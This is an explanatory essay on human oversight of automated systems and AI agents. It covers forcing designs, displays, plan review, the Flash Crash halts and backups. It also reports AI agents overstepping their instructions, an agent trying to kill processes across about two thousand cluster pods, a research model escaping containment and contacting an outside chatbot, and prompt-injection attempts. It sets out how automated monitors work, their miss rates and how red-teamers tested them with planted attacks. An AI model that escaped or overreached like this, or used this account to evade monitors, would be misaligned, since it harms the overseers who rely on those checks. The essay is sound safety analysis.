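When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the advice. There was no real gain in accuracy over all the questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of right answers from about 72% to 67%, presumably because some people rejected good advice after thinking it over.

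That trade-off matters more as the machine improves. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong once in 100 decisions, forcing would correct about two wrong decisions in every 1,000 and make about 50 right ones wrong. Forcing would still be worthwhile if the two errors would have destroyed a database and the 50 only required a retry.

A 30-second wait on each of 100 approval prompts would also take 50 minutes of a developer's day. The three designs' results did not differ significantly, so one that takes less time might work as well, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

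People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the forcing designs, but they were also the ones who trusted and liked them significantly less. This is a problem for employers because a developer who dislikes a safeguard can often switch it off. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to change the outcome.

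Forcing measures don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

### Showing what the automation is doing

*AI Watchdog* reports that five studies with 731 participants in total found that explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch.

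The form of the explanation also matters. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Their accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it listed possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong advice. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can check each step against the scan, while a list of credible diagnoses gives them nothing specific to check.

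A display can also show the situation itself and leave the person to judge. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes two experiments on this. In one, people moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, by following a guidance line, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. After six runs without a failure, the researchers fed in wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table. The autopilot, which had given the best results until then, gave the worst. People who steered along the line themselves had gained less in normal runs but lost little when the line was wrong.

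Keeping the person at the controls therefore protects against failure but sacrifices some speed. Wickens hoped that a better display could prevent that loss. In the other experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Controllers normally see the traffic from above, which makes heights hard to judge, so half of the participants also got a side view. After several sessions of perfect advice, the aid directed an aircraft into the path of another.

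The side view helped a little in routine work and a great deal at that first failure. Controllers who had it also answered questions about the airspace more accurately. Wickens is one of the main proponents of the lumberjack effect, and he pooled two studies to get this result, so an independent replication would be useful. But the side view's benefit makes sense, because it let controllers see the second aircraft whatever the aid recommended.

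The checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study lacked that independence because it relied on the agent's own account. For the developer moving a database, the equivalent of the side view would be a line at the top of the screen showing the connected database's address and number of rows, both read from the database instead of the agent's summary.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A good display doesn't help someone who has stopped looking at it. A developer with ten minutes of attention for a job could answer 75 approval prompts at eight seconds each, or read one plan carefully. Reading the plan lets the developer ask, before the agent starts, which database it will touch, what it will delete and how to undo the deletion.

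Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but this doesn't show that they reject the right ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies cognitive forcing to the plans of an AI writing assistant, and warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance.

A plan won't show every bad command, so something must also restrict the agent to what the developer approved. A technician could give the agent an account that can read the live database but not change it. If the job requires changes, the alternative is to check individual actions automatically and involve a person in only a few.

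### Automated checks that pass on few actions

The check in Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by what they could damage. The agent can freely read files and edit code inside the project, because the developer can review and undo those edits. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower model reasons about whether the user authorised it. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

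Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of them (8.5%), and adding the slower stage reduced that to about 40 (0.4%). However, the slower stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate of the full check could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

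The check has stopped some serious accidents. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran. The payroll company Gusto reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, few enough for a developer to look at each one.

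### Why the production comparison is not a trial

In everyday use, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was lower with the automated check at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whichever mode people use. If 59% of the manual sessions but only 16% of the automated ones involved live systems, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even if the check prevented no harm.

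The same doubt applies to the finding that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. Keen users may both choose auto mode and write more code. Anthropic could settle both questions by randomly assigning the starting mode for some new users and grading a random sample of their sessions, flagged or not.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its internal research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that automatic classifiers pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. A person then sees only a few cases that a machine has already examined. This suits human attention much better than a scrolling log, but it works only if the earlier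 layers pass on the cases that matter.

### The Flash Crash and a five-second halt

Some failures happen too fast for a person to stop, even with a perfect alert. During the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment fund had set a program to sell a very large number of E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

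The price of the E-Mini fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second halt was too short for anyone to diagnose the market. It seems to have worked by interrupting the machines' reactions to each other and giving buyers time to return. This is a single case, and the price might have recovered anyway, but the regulators credited the halt.

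Other pauses that afternoon did less good. Many trading firms' own systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then withdrew from the market, which left individual shares with hardly any buyers, and a few shares traded for a cent. A pause can therefore cause damage if parts of the system that depend on the stopped part keep running. Regulators responded by having the exchanges halt trading in a share everywhere at once if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The halt lasted five minutes, which is long enough for a person to find out something useful.

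A company could give a coding agent a similar rule, such as an automatic halt after it deletes 1,000 rows in a minute. This would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request erased everything, so actions like that need a delay before they take effect.

### Delays and backups

The simplest way to add a delay is for the database service to hide deleted data immediately and erase it later. The delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. If an agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening and the developer returns at nine on Monday morning, 48 hours is too short and 72 is enough. The company pays for the extra storage and needs an exception for data that it must erase quickly, such as a leaked password.

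A working backup serves the same purpose. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, started deleting a database directory on the wrong server. According to GitLab's public account, the engineer noticed within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained by the time the deletion stopped. GitLab found that none of its five ways of copying or backing up data was working reliably. It recovered using a copy an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier.

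The engineer reacted as quickly as anyone could ask. But GitLab did not periodically test its backups by restoring them, which it could have done when nothing was urgent.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took a further two and a half hours for staff to end the run manually.

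Noticing the problem took at most 18 minutes of that time. The rest went to a step that everyone may have assumed was happening automatically. An acknowledgement records only that a person has seen an alert, so a company also needs a signal that the machine has stopped and someone assigned to wait for it.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system for stopping research jobs. The company says the system tracks jobs that use models across its research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that monitoring models read a job's reasoning and actions and can either raise an alarm or order a stop. After a stop order, the system refuses the job's next request for model output.

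With a halt like that, the September run could have ended less than 19 minutes after it went wrong. The system also blocks all requests if it breaks down, so work does not continue without the safeguard. It covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is trying to make the halt immediate. However, cutting off a model's output does not recall a command the model has already sent.

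### Whether checks only move the problem

Nearly all of these measures rely on another machine. Three language models set the physicians' traffic light, a Claude model checks Claude Code's commands, and models decide which of OpenAI's jobs need attention. This arguably leaves the original difficulty in place, because people who can't tell whether an agent is right can't tell whether its checker is right either. The agent and the checker may make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company. People also tend to stop questioning a checker that rarely fails. Anthropic's testers caught only about one in 20 of the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

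People can measure how good an automated check is without working at its speed. A supervisor has to judge an agent's deletion before it happens, but an auditor can run the check on a thousand recorded actions overnight, read the results over a week, and repeat the test after every change. Planting actions already known to be dangerous also means the auditor doesn't have to spot them.

Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the check had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It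 would be hard to measure the performance of a person clicking through prompts this exactly, or to improve it this quickly.

In another outside evaluation, none of the attempts to hijack recent Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against the same models without auto mode's check, so the evaluation shows little about how much the check helped.

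Auditing real work also takes a long time when harm is rare. If an auditor reads 500 randomly chosen actions that the check allowed and finds no harmful ones, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 actions and find no harmful ones, which would take 250 hours at half a minute each. The auditor would also miss some harmful actions, as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment missed incorrect assertions. Planting errors avoids both problems, but it tests the check only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

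OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, proposes applying the same principle before a model runs. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that the earlier evidence did not cover. People would have weeks to examine such a case, but they would still have to decide whether tests on the previous model are enough evidence about the next one.
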